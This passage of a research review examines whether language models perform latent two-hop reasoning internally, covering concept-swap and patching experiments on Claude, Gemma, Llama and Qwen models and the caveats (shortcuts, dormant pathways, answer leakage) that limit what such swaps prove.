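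For that test, the team used 50 two-hop prompts with known intermediates. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate, so they could not favour pairs that worked. A swap counted as a success only if the answer matching the new intermediate became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

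These rates are strong evidence that the models often use the intermediate concept, since the matching answer would rarely come first by chance. The gap between Haiku and the two larger models is less certain, because a 16-point difference on 50 prompts is about eight prompts.

The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut on those questions or used the intermediate in a form that one J-lens vector does not capture. The much higher rate in the 4B Gemma model probably reflects an easier test, limited to capitals, rather than better reasoning. The Claude models date from 2025 and the open models from before mid-2026, so the rates may not carry over to the newest models.

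The Anthropic team asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and it gave the Chinese word for "big". The J-lens showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The intermediate here is the answer in English, so the result is better evidence for a separate translation step than for the model chaining facts together.

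In the other case, the model saw a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending in A. It was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping them changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one, which a general push towards either letter would not do. Both reversals matter because, with only two possible answers, almost any disturbance could produce one by luck.

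### One swap across many questions

Because the California representation might simply carry some "Sacramento" with it, the Anthropic team tested how far one representation serves different purposes. They used prompts that asked for France's capital, the language most people there speak, and its continent. In each prompt, they made the same swap, replacing the J-lens vector for France with the one for China at every token position across a band of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

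The word "France" appears in these prompts, so they are one-step questions and don't test whether the model works out an unspoken middle step. They do show that the China vector doesn't just encode "Beijing". If it did, the language question would have produced "Beijing" or kept its old answer. The swap changes the country, and later parts of the model look up the fact each question asks for.

The full experiment tested 192 swaps, and doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve ordered pairs of items to swap per question. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, in line with how strongly the original concept was present before the swap. The researchers think number words may have done poorly because the model handles small integers outside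 the J-space, or because it represents them inside it in a form that the vectors for the number tokens do not match.

Zahedi and colleagues found a similar split between names and ordinary words in Gemma-3-4B-it. Their prompts contained five worked examples and then a new item, such as "France", which they swapped for another at its own token. They compared this swap with a random change of the same size and with copying the whole vector from a prompt containing the other item.

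| Task | J-lens swap at its best layer | Random change | Whole vector copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

Copying the whole vector works on all four tasks, so the model uses the information at that token. The J-lens swap works only when the item is a name. On the two tasks with names, failed swaps left the original answer in place, which suggests that the edit was too weak and had not damaged the model. The edit moved the vector by only 1% to 5% of its length.

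The researchers attribute the results for ordinary words to the averaging behind the J-lens. Averaging keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts, and a word with many meanings does different things in different places. "Flat" has 24 senses in WordNet, a large dictionary database, while "decorative" has one. Among the words they tested, those with more senses ranked lower in the lens at their own token. If they are right, a low success rate for a category reflects the lens as much as the model.

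### Carrying the country from one puzzle to another

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses activation patching in a way that largely avoids copying the answer along with the intermediate concept. In its puzzles, the model must infer a rule from examples, as in "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The correct continuation is "Ottawa", the capital of Oshawa's country. The prompt mentions neither the country nor the idea of a capital. Other puzzles start from a university or a landmark, or have the country's telephone code as the answer. With 20 examples, Google's open model Gemma-2-27B was highly accurate.

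The researchers looked for attention heads that identify the country. Each attention layer is made up of several heads. They saved the output of two heads in layer 24 at the last token of a puzzle about telephone codes that ended in "Oshawa", and inserted it into a puzzle about capitals that ended in "Florence". The model then gave substantial probability to "Ottawa", although the correct answers to the two puzzles were Canada's telephone code and "Rome". The inserted output must have supplied Canada, and the rest of the model must have supplied the idea of a capital.

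The team ran this test with university-to-code puzzles as the source and city-to-capital puzzles as the target. The answer that combined the source's country with the target's question ranked in the model's top ten at least 73% of the time, and first more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, its rank was typically in the hundreds or thousands. These two heads also produced similar outputs whenever the country was the same, whatever the puzzle asked. The effect grew with the number of examples in the prompt. In the 2B version of Gemma 2, which was much less accurate, the team found only a weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism.

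Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for heads with this job in two much larger open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked the same two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They scored each head by how much more it mattered when the model had to infer the intermediate than when the prompt supplied it. High-scoring heads are candidates for carrying the intermediate to the answer. Some of them worked across all five languages, but the sets specific to each language had almost no heads in common.

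The team then replaced the outputs of the shared heads with their averages. This made the correct answers less likely, with an effect 39 to 89 times as large as doing the same to randomly chosen heads. Strengthening the shared heads corrected the answers to up to 51.7% of the questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language.

These models often fail two-step questions even when they can recall both facts. For the English tests, Kim and colleagues kept 10,059 questions for which Llama could recall each fact separately and could not produce the answer from a shortened prompt. Llama answered only 3,538 of them correctly. The rescues suggest that in some failures the model computes the intermediate answer but passes it on too weakly.

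These tests amplify or remove whatever the heads carry, so they don't show that it is the intermediate. To check the language-specific heads, the researchers inserted a hidden state into another prompt and let the model describe it. For a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, the model wrote "Australia". The check was lenient because the hidden state came from the head's whole layer, and the head passed if the intermediate appeared anywhere in the text of a single trial. The exchange between puzzles in Gemma-2-27B is stronger evidence, though it concerns a different model.

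### Flags and vision-language models

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so a two-step question can start from an image. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) showed the Canadian flag to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and asked for the country's capital. The model has to recognise Canada and then retrieve Ottawa.

They first exchanged the J-lens coordinates of Canada and Australia. The model then said "Australia" when asked which country the flag represented, but still said "Ottawa" when asked for the capital. The swap changed the country the model named but not the information it used to find the capital.

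Huang and Wang reasoned that a country which enters through an image may be spread over many vocabulary directions, since no single word anchors it. They compared the model's vector for the Canadian flag with its average for other flags, and chose the tokens whose J-lens vectors best rebuilt the difference. For Canada, the list of 25 tokens included "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". They then ran the model on the Australian flag with the same question and copied over the part of its activations that lies along the chosen directions for either country:

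h′ = (I − P) h_Canada + P h_Australia.

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space of those directions, and I − P keeps the rest. With this wider replacement, the model answered "Canberra". Across 50 flags, using five chosen tokens per country redirected nearly every capital answer, while using about eight tokens per country for spellings, translations and other forms of the name redirected fewer than half.

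The wider replacement works better but is harder to interpret. Unlike a coordinate swap, it takes its content from a run where the model answers the same question about Australia, and by the later layers that run contains the answer, "Canberra". Huang and Wang reduced this problem by leaving the names of capitals out when they chose directions. But the directions for a country and its capital probably overlap, and the main experiment edited every decoder layer, so some of the success may come from copying the answer.

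The same caution applies to their other tests. In one, they used the same set of country directions for questions about a country's name, three-letter code, capital, currency code, continent, internet domain and telephone code. Replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed "Dublin" to "Tunis" and "EUR" to "TND", but the domain and telephone code did not change to Tunisia's. Over 51 pairs of countries, swaps using the larger sets of directions changed most answers to those of the replacement country, though telephone codes were still the least reliable.

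A further 40 cases added another step, with questions about something connected to the capital, such as its river, airport code or main railway station. When the researchers replaced Canada with Greece and asked for the region containing the capital, "Ottawa, Ontario" became "Athens, Attica". When they replaced Denmark with Jamaica, the airport code changed from "CPH" to Singapore's "SIN" instead of Jamaica's "KIN". Changing the country alone redirected some of the final answers, and changing the capital's directions as well raised the success rate for every set of directions they tried.

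Huang and Wang also tested whether the model needs the country directions for its original answer. They ran the model on a real flag and on a plain grey image, which left it unable to answer, and swapped the country component between the two runs. Adding the real flag's component to the grey run, with 35 tokens per country, restored about 85% of the capital answers. Putting the grey run's component into the real run usually didn't stop the model from answering correctly, so it can often manage without the country component. Only 15% of the examples passed both tests, with the answer restored in the grey run and lost in the real one.

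Across nine models from three families (Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3), removing the country component broke the answer less often as model size increased within a family. Larger models may have more ways to get from the flag to the capital, or they may represent the country in more directions than the 25 tokens in this test could capture. In either case, a swap could redirect an answer that the model could also have reached without the swapped component.

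## Shortcut associations and the tests that exclude them

The larger vision-language models that Huang and Wang tested may have produced some capitals without first identifying the country. Text-only models can take several such shortcuts, and a test that rules out one may not rule out the others.

### Three kinds of shortcut

The earlier question about Scarlett Johansson leads from her birth year, 1984, to the host of that year's Summer Olympics, the United States.

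In a subject–answer association, the subject's name raises the answer's score regardless of the relation between them, because training texts often mention the two together. For example, if asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Johansson turned 24, a model relying on the association would answer "United States". The correct answer is China, because she turned 24 in 2008.

In a relation guess, the wording of the second relation makes one answer likely whatever the subject. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is the best guess for any question about the host. If the question asks which country hosted them in the year Rihanna was born, 1988, the right answer is South Korea, but a guessing model would still answer the United States.

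A model may have memorised the combined fact from a single sentence, such as one saying that the Olympics came to Los Angeles in the year Johansson was born. Changing the subject or the relation does not expose this shortcut, because the model may answer the new question by chaining. To exclude it, researchers have to know what the training text contains or ask about combined facts that nobody has written down.

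In all three cases the answer does not depend on the intermediate, which is what makes them shortcuts. An unusual order of events inside the model does not by itself make something a shortcut. For example, a model might use the word "capital" to bring up several state capitals in its early layers and use Texas to select one of them later. Austin would then be readable in the activations before Texas, but the answer would still depend on Texas, so the model would have taken a latent step.

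The chain and the shortcut can also work at once, as they do in the Dallas graph. If the chain adds 3 to the score of "Austin", the association with Dallas adds 2, and the next-best answer scores 1, then removing either route still leaves "Austin" on top. So when the answer stays the same after the intermediate is removed, the model may still have been using it. A swap can also succeed while a shortcut is active.

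### Testing each hop in LLaMA-2

In February 2024, about a year before the Dallas swap, Yang and colleagues looked for the chain in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested each hop separately so they could detect the chain even on prompts where the model's answer came from another route.

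For the first hop, they took the vector at the end of a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'", applied the logit lens, and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They call this the entity recall score. Then they changed either the subject ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") so that the description no longer referred to Stevie Wonder. If the model works out who the description refers to, the original prompt should score higher more often than the 50% expected by chance.

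Changing the relation is the stricter test, because both prompts contain "Superstition". If the model merely associated the song with the singer, it would probably score the two prompts about the same.

For the second hop, they needed to know whether the model uses Stevie Wonder once it has him. They compared its predictions for two prompts, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two sets of next-token probabilities, their consistency score is

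consistency = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂),

where H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one set of probabilities predicts the other badly. They then considered a small push to the vector x at one layer, in the direction that raises entity recall fastest:

x̂ = x + α∇recall(x).

If consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero, then strengthening the representation of Stevie Wonder makes the model respond to the two-hop prompt more as it does to the direct question about him. They counted how often this happened, and chance was again 50%. The table shows the results at the best layer for each model.

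| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, subject changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Only the first hop improved with model size. Both hops succeeded together on at most 46% of prompts in the 7B model, against 25% by chance. The joint success rate did not grow with model size in tests that changed the subject, but it rose from 38% at 7B to 43% at 70B in tests that changed the relation.

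The paper is better known for a stronger claim, that for some types of question the models use the chain on more than 80% of prompts. But the 80% applies to each hop separately. The threshold for both hops together was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a type could pass with both hops succeeding on 64% of its prompts. Up to 12 of the 52 types passed. One type that passed in every model asked for the national anthem of the country led by a named president, with joint rates between 66% and 82%.

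The large differences between types are probably the most durable result. The second-hop figures record only whether a tiny push moves the predictions in the right direction, not how far, so 64% is not the share of answers that depend on the intermediate. Yang and colleagues also did not try to remove questions with shortcuts in this study. On the other hand, they tracked only one layer at a time, so they may have missed chains spread over several.

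### When the second hop starts too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Hopping Too Late* that the second hop can lag behind because the model runs out of layers. Layers run once, in a fixed order, and each fact seems to sit mainly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. If a model identifies Stevie Wonder at layer 20 but stores his mother's name around layer 10, it has already passed the layers where it could look up her name. In the models they studied, the intermediate appeared in early layers and the answer to the second hop in later ones.

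They tested the idea with back-patching. They saved the vector at one token from a later layer and put it back at the same token in an earlier layer, which gave the model a second pass through the middle layers in which to do the later computation. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, some back-patch produced the right answer.

The back-patching results also depended on the token. At the end of the description, back-patching worked in the lower layers, where the model is resolving the first hop. At the last token of the prompt, it worked best with vectors from the upper layers, which handle the second hop. In the LLaMA models, the last token gave the higher success rate, which suggests that the second hop failed more often, in agreement with the LLaMA-2 measurements.

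The 66% figure is generous because it is the best result among the models and counts a question as rescued if any combination of source and target layers worked. Someone using the method to correct answers would have to choose the layers beforehand. The result does show that the model had the knowledge it needed for many of the questions it failed. It is less clear that a late second hop caused the failures, since a vector from an upper layer may already contain a weak trace of the answer, and passing it through the layers again could strengthen that trace.

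### Answers that appear before the intermediate

In *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues challenge the view that models work through the hops of a question in order. They tested two open models, GPT-J-6B (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024), on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops. Like Kim and colleagues, they used Patchscopes, a method that has the model describe a vector's contents in a second prompt. They recorded the earliest layer at which the description named each entity in the chain.

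If a model works through the hops in order, the first intermediate should become readable before the final answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The final answer became readable before the first intermediate in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

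The paper also says that two-hop questions show no inversion. This is true on average, with the intermediate coming about five layers before the answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the 37%. In GPT-J, the first intermediate was readable well before the answer on average, even with four hops. In Llama 3, the gap shrank to a fraction of a layer under the two strictest filters for removing descriptions that had little to do with the question. Early layers produce noisy descriptions, and a noisy description can name a common country by luck. The inversion is therefore much better supported for long chains than for the two-hop questions used in swaps.

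To explain it, they treat the answer as a mixture of routes:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question),

summed over all routes. One route goes hop by hop. In another, the early layers at the last token recall the answer directly from the wording of the question, which the paper compares to intuition, and attention in deeper layers then selects among whatever the model has recalled. Direct recall of this kind is a shortcut as defined above. If chaining has a weight of 0.7 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, and direct recall has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 40% of the time, the model's probability for the right answer is 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68.

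They also tested whether the model uses the information that becomes readable early. They ran each question with noise added to the subject, then copied single activations from the noisy run into a normal one. In GPT-J, damaging the early layers at the last few tokens hurt the right answer more than damaging the subject token did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. The weaker model seems to have relied more on direct recall, at least on questions that both kinds of model can sometimes get right.

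Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching the same way, as a boost to early recall of the answer rather than extra time for the second hop. Existing results do not show which interpretation is correct. The paper does rule out treating layer order by itself as proof of chaining, or its absence as proof of a shortcut.

### Questions with the shortcuts taken out

Researchers can also remove shortcuts from the questions. In November 2024, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a test set for this purpose. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, which guards against subject–answer associations and most memorised sentences. They also removed questions that a model could guess and questions where part of a name gives away the answer, such as when a university's name contains the city asked about.

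They then took the questions for which a model knows both single facts and measured the share it answers correctly without writing anything in between, which they call latent composability. The best models reached about 80% when the intermediate was a country and about 5% when it was a year. The Johansson question goes through 1984, so by this measure it is a type that models almost never chain. The models did far better with written reasoning.

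Most of the two-hop swaps described so far went through a US state or a country, as in the Dallas prompt, the capital questions in Gemma and the flags. Latent chaining is strongest for these intermediates, so the success rates may not extend to others.

Filtering is limited because nobody can check every document a large model was trained on. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, call it notoriously hard at the scale of a full training corpus and use invented facts instead.

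They made up 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and taught them to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, to encourage the models to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts.

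On those 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts and usually got the two-hop question right when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. Throughout training, the two open models assigned the correct answers about the same probability as randomly shuffled ones.

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the order of layers caused the failure. If facts landed in layers at random, about half the chains would have their facts in a usable order, so if order were the only problem, accuracy should be around 50%, not at chance. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. This procedure also damaged its recall of the single facts, so it is not a clean test, but together with the 50% argument it shows that a shortage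 of later layers doesn't fully explain the failure. Training the model to represent the intermediate at the right place didn't help either.

The models did succeed when only one of the two facts was invented. A model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often answer correctly when asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No text links this Kevin to Python's creator, so the model cannot have relied on a subject–answer association or a memorised sentence. Guessing from the relation alone would give the same person for everyone, whatever language they liked. This is the clearest evidence from behaviour alone that language models can take a latent step.

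The models also combined two invented facts that had appeared in the same fine-tuning document or in the same prompt. Their success on real questions may therefore depend on the two facts appearing close together in the training text, even when no sentence connects them.

### How much training latent chaining needs

The failure with two invented facts raises the question of whether models can learn to chain such facts if they see enough examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on an invented world of 500 people and 20 relations, such as instructor and teacher. They linked people at random, so the models could not guess answers from patterns in the relations. The training text contained every individual fact and a sample of multi-hop questions, and the researchers tested the models on questions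 outside that sample.

The models reached near-perfect accuracy with two, three and four hops, but the amount of training data they needed rose steeply with the number of hops. The table converts the amounts of training data into numbers of questions. For three and four hops, it shows the smallest amount tested that gave over 80% accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that sufficed | With easier questions taught first |
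|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last column is for curriculum learning, which starts training with two-hop questions and adds longer ones in stages. The column counts only questions of the target length. Mixing all lengths from the start helped much less.

The amount of training data needed depends mainly on the number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops of a four-hop question, the model learned the task from 20,000 questions, although it still had to combine four facts.

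The models could answer two-hop questions here but not with the invented spouses, probably because of what they had practised. Each person at the start of a chain has 400 possible two-hop questions, and about half of them were in the training set. A test question therefore reused people, and usually facts, that the model had already combined in other ways. The people in the held-out spouse chains had never appeared in a direct two-hop question. Practice in chaining some facts seems to transfer poorly to facts that a model has only seen on their own.

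Large models learn from ordinary text, where writers often use a country to connect one fact to another, such as a city to its currency or language, but seldom use a year this way. This could explain the gap between 80% and 5%, though nobody has shown that it does.

The trained models resolved the hops in order. Probes recovered all the intermediate entities at the last token, and activation patching showed that the answer depended on the first hop's entity in the first layer, on the second hop's mainly in layers two and three, and so on upwards. This neat order contrasts with Llama 3. In a world of random links, a model has no associations to use as shortcuts, which may be why it looks up each hop in turn.

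Yao and colleagues also prove that depth has to grow with the number of hops. For a model with L layers, H attention heads, vectors of length d and numbers stored in p bits, and assuming that attention does not depend on who the question is about, some sets of relations require

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers for k hops. The bound is very loose. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768 and H = 12, and with p = 32 the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the formula demands a second layer only after millions of hops. It establishes that depth must grow eventually, and says nothing about why two or three hops are already hard.

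### Accuracy without written reasoning in newer models

Counts in Liu and colleagues give a baseline from 2024. When Llama 3 8B knew every fact involved, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions. GPT-J correctly answered 44%, 27% and 19%. Both models' figures include any correct answers that came from shortcuts. The larger Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 35% of the English questions that Kim and colleagues had screened for shortcuts.

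*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) tested much larger open models on questions such as which letter comes last in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. The model has to find Chandigarh and then its last letter. Few texts connect Haryana with the letter h, so this design largely avoids subject–answer associations and memorised sentences, although a model could still gain a little by guessing common final letters. The models had to answer 637 such questions without writing out any reasoning. In a second condition, meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, came between the question and the answer.

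| Model | Direct answer | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 480B | 43% | 47% |

The second hop here depends on spelling, not on a fact about the world, so the results are not directly comparable with those for capitals or spouses. They do show large models taking a latent step on most of these questions. Filler dots improve the results, even though they add only positions, where the model can do more work in parallel, and no layers. This suggests that running out of layers is not the only cause of failure.

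Combining two retrieved facts is harder. On sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, DeepSeek V3 was right 21% of the time and Kimi K2 27%. With filler dots, the rates rose to 24% and 36%. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, the logit lens still showed both atomic numbers at the dots, but not their total. The model had retrieved both facts and failed to add them, much as the second hop lagged behind the first in LLaMA-2.

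To test whether the model uses the information stored at the dots, Brauer and colleagues gave it questions that add a retrieved fact to a given number, and copied its stored state at the dots from one question to another. The answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and became its actual answer in 13% of cases.

DeepSeek V3 dates from December 2024 and Kimi K2 from July 2025, so both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in writing, got 39% of the two-fact sums right with its written reasoning suppressed, and 48% with filler. The rise from 27% to 39% between Kimi versions suggests that latent chaining is still improving, though the test conditions were not identical.

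## What a successful swap proves and what it leaves open

When a model answers "Sacramento" after a swap, it is tempting to conclude that it normally reaches "Austin" by way of Texas. For the Dallas prompt, that conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

1. The exchanged vectors or features stand for Texas and California, and not for Austin and Sacramento.
2. The exchange changes the state and nothing else.
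3. The model gets from California to "Sacramento" by the same computation that normally takes it from Texas to "Austin".
4. Therefore the unaltered model reaches "Austin" through Texas.

Experiments can support or undermine the first three claims. Even if all three are true, they imply only a weak form of the fourth, that some of the support for "Austin" comes through Texas.

### Whether the vector already contains the answer

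A feature may represent more than its label suggests. Lindsey and colleagues report that one of their Texas features also activates on text about the state's law and government. They don't think the legal side matters much on the Dallas prompt, but state governments are based in state capitals, so such a feature could push slightly towards "Austin", and its Californian counterpart towards "Sacramento". J-lens vectors could have the same problem. If the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6", swapping them would change the answer without the model performing a second hop.

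Swapping an intermediate might change the answer merely because the intermediate's vector already contains some of the answer's vector. Suppose the spider vector were one-tenth "8" and the ant vector one-tenth "6". An activation containing 3 units of spider would then contain 0.3 units of "8", and swapping spider for ant would turn those into 0.3 units of "6". Swapping "8" for "6" directly at the same layer would do the same. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the two kinds of swap on the same prompts. If the hidden portion of the answer were what changed the output, both swaps should start to work at the same depth in the model. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of "approximately 17 percent".

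The paper doesn't say what the 17% gap between the two swaps is a percentage of. It numbers layers from 0 to 100, so if the answer swap took effect at layer 70, the intermediate swap would have taken effect at either 53 (17 points earlier) or 58 (17% of 70 earlier). The gap is probably in points, because the team measured 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4.2 points apart, and four such steps make 16.7. On either reading, the intermediate swap took effect at an earlier layer than the answer swap, as a two-step computation requires. The comparison covers only successful swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 35 of the 50 questions.

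*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, contains responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might have one general direction for Frenchness, which gives France when combined with a "country" direction and Paris when combined with a "capital city" direction. It could then work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the sentence needs a capital, and add the two directions. Swapping France for another country would change the Frenchness and therefore the answer, even though the model never looked up the capital of a country it had identified.

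If the France and Paris vectors share the same Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better, so Nanda thinks this alternative explanation is unlikely there.

His own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, gave a different result on two-hop questions. Swapping the intermediate had a weak effect, and swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate". He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are related in the simple way just described. The results on translation and on text with typos replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, which he says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. He is still convinced by the paper's central claim that models store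 intermediate results in a shared working memory.

The Qwen result matters because most of the two-hop swaps in open models concern capitals, where Nanda's alternative is most plausible. A high success rate on capitals doesn't rule it out unless researchers also swap the answers and compare the depths.

Some other swaps are hard to explain by what the vectors already contain. In the experiment where a model chose between A and B, "switch" meant B only because the record of earlier choices ended in A. A vector averaged over unrelated texts cannot contain that link, and Nanda says he has no good alternative explanation for this case. The swap between puzzles in Gemma-2-27B gives similar evidence for countries, because the inserted output came from a puzzle about telephone codes.

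### What stays behind after a swap

A coordinate swap only makes changes within the plane of its two vectors. A model's representation of Texas may extend beyond that plane, in which case the swap leaves part of the representation in place.

The Anthropic team tested swaps on 90 two-hop prompts, using each intermediate's mean-difference vector as its probe. This vector doesn't depend on the J-lens. They approximated it with 25 J-lens vectors, and this J-space part typically accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. They then ran the swap separately with the J-space part and with the remainder.

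| What the team exchanged | Share of prompts where the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space part of the two probes | 61% |
| The remainder of the two probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

The smaller part of the representation therefore has most of the effect on the answer. Swapping the remainder still succeeded on 28% of prompts, or about 25. In the last test, the team held the original concept's J-lens coordinates at their unswapped values, so later layers could not use them to register the new concept. Successes fell to about five prompts. The researchers conclude that the remainder mostly works indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

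Clamping weakens this conclusion a little because it keeps Texas in the J-space at its usual strength while the remainder pushes towards California. If the J-space contributes 2 to "Austin" and the remainder contributes 1 to "Sacramento", the model will still answer "Austin", although the remainder has an effect of its own. The 6% is therefore evidence that the remainder rarely outweighs the J-space, but the remainder may still have a separate route to the answer.

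After a J-lens swap, the activations contain the concept of California in the J-space and much of the concept of Texas elsewhere, a mixture that would be unusual in ordinary text. The answer still follows California in most cases. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. Researchers have a reason to make the swap stronger, since it removes only a fraction of the old concept, but a stronger swap also amplifies anything else the vectors contain. The same concern applies to the feature swaps that needed activations far above their normal range.

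### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a part of the model that is inactive in normal use. Suppose an activation has two entries, and its value is (1, 0) on the Dallas prompt, which is about Texas, and (−1, 0) on the Oakland prompt, which is about California. No later layer uses the first entry, but a negative value in the second would make later layers produce "Sacramento". The model normally answers "Austin" from a shortcut.

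Now suppose a researcher exchanges only the amount of the activation that lies along the direction (1, 1).

1. The Dallas activation contains 0.5 of this direction, and the Oakland activation contains −0.5.
2. Replacing 0.5 with −0.5 means subtracting (1, 1) from the Dallas activation.
3. The result is (0, −1).

The second entry is now negative, so the model answers "Sacramento". The model never uses the state, although the swap appears to show that it does. The first entry tracks the state but has no effect on the answer. The swap changes the answer only because its direction also includes the second entry, which affects the answer but never tracks the state. Copying the whole Oakland activation would have given (−1, 0) and left the answer at "Austin".

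Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and tested the directions.

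The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction that best flips the answers, because that direction may work through a dormant pathway. The J-lens avoids this search by computing its vectors from unrelated texts, before anyone chooses a two-hop question. But it selects directions for their effect on the output, whether or not the model's activity normally varies along them, so it could still pick up a dormant pathway.

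Copying whole activations is a useful check because the model itself produced every value at that location. In the example above, the copy fails but the narrow swap succeeds. For capitals in Gemma-3-4B-it, however, Zahedi and colleagues found that the copy worked more often than the J-lens swap.

Mean differences also avoid the problem, because an entry that has the same value with and without the concept cancels out. On the arithmetic problem that goes through 21 and 42, mean-difference vectors worked in the same bands of layers as the J-lens vectors. Nanda thinks this agreement rules out a fair number of ways the result could be spurious.

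The test on 90 prompts is harder to interpret, because splitting a mean difference can bring back a dormant entry. In the example, the difference between the two activations, (2, 0), splits into (1, 1) along the direction (1, 1) and a remainder of (1, −1). Swapping the first part would produce "Sacramento" through the dormant entry, but swapping the remainder would push that entry the other way, towards "Austin". The team found that swapping the remainder moved 28% of answers to the new concept. This is evidence that dormant pathways aren't the general explanation, though they could still explain the results on particular prompts.

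### A flipped answer and a shortcut can go together

Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer on almost every prompt they investigated. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through a general route that promotes sports whenever the word "sport" appears. A swap changes only one route, so the others can still support the original answer.

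Suppose the route through Texas (the chain) adds x to the score of "Austin", and the direct association with Dallas adds d. Suppose also that a swap at normal strength moves all of x to "Sacramento" and leaves d unchanged. A swap at double strength then overshoots, as in the earlier worked example. It adds 2x to "Sacramento" and changes the chain's contribution to "Austin" from x to −x.

| Chain (x) | Direct route (d) | Swap strength | Score of "Sacramento" | Score of "Austin" | Answer |
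|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | normal | 3 | 1 | Sacramento |
| 1.5 | 2 | normal | 1.5 | 2 | Austin |
| 1.5 | 2 | double | 3 | 0.5 | Sacramento |

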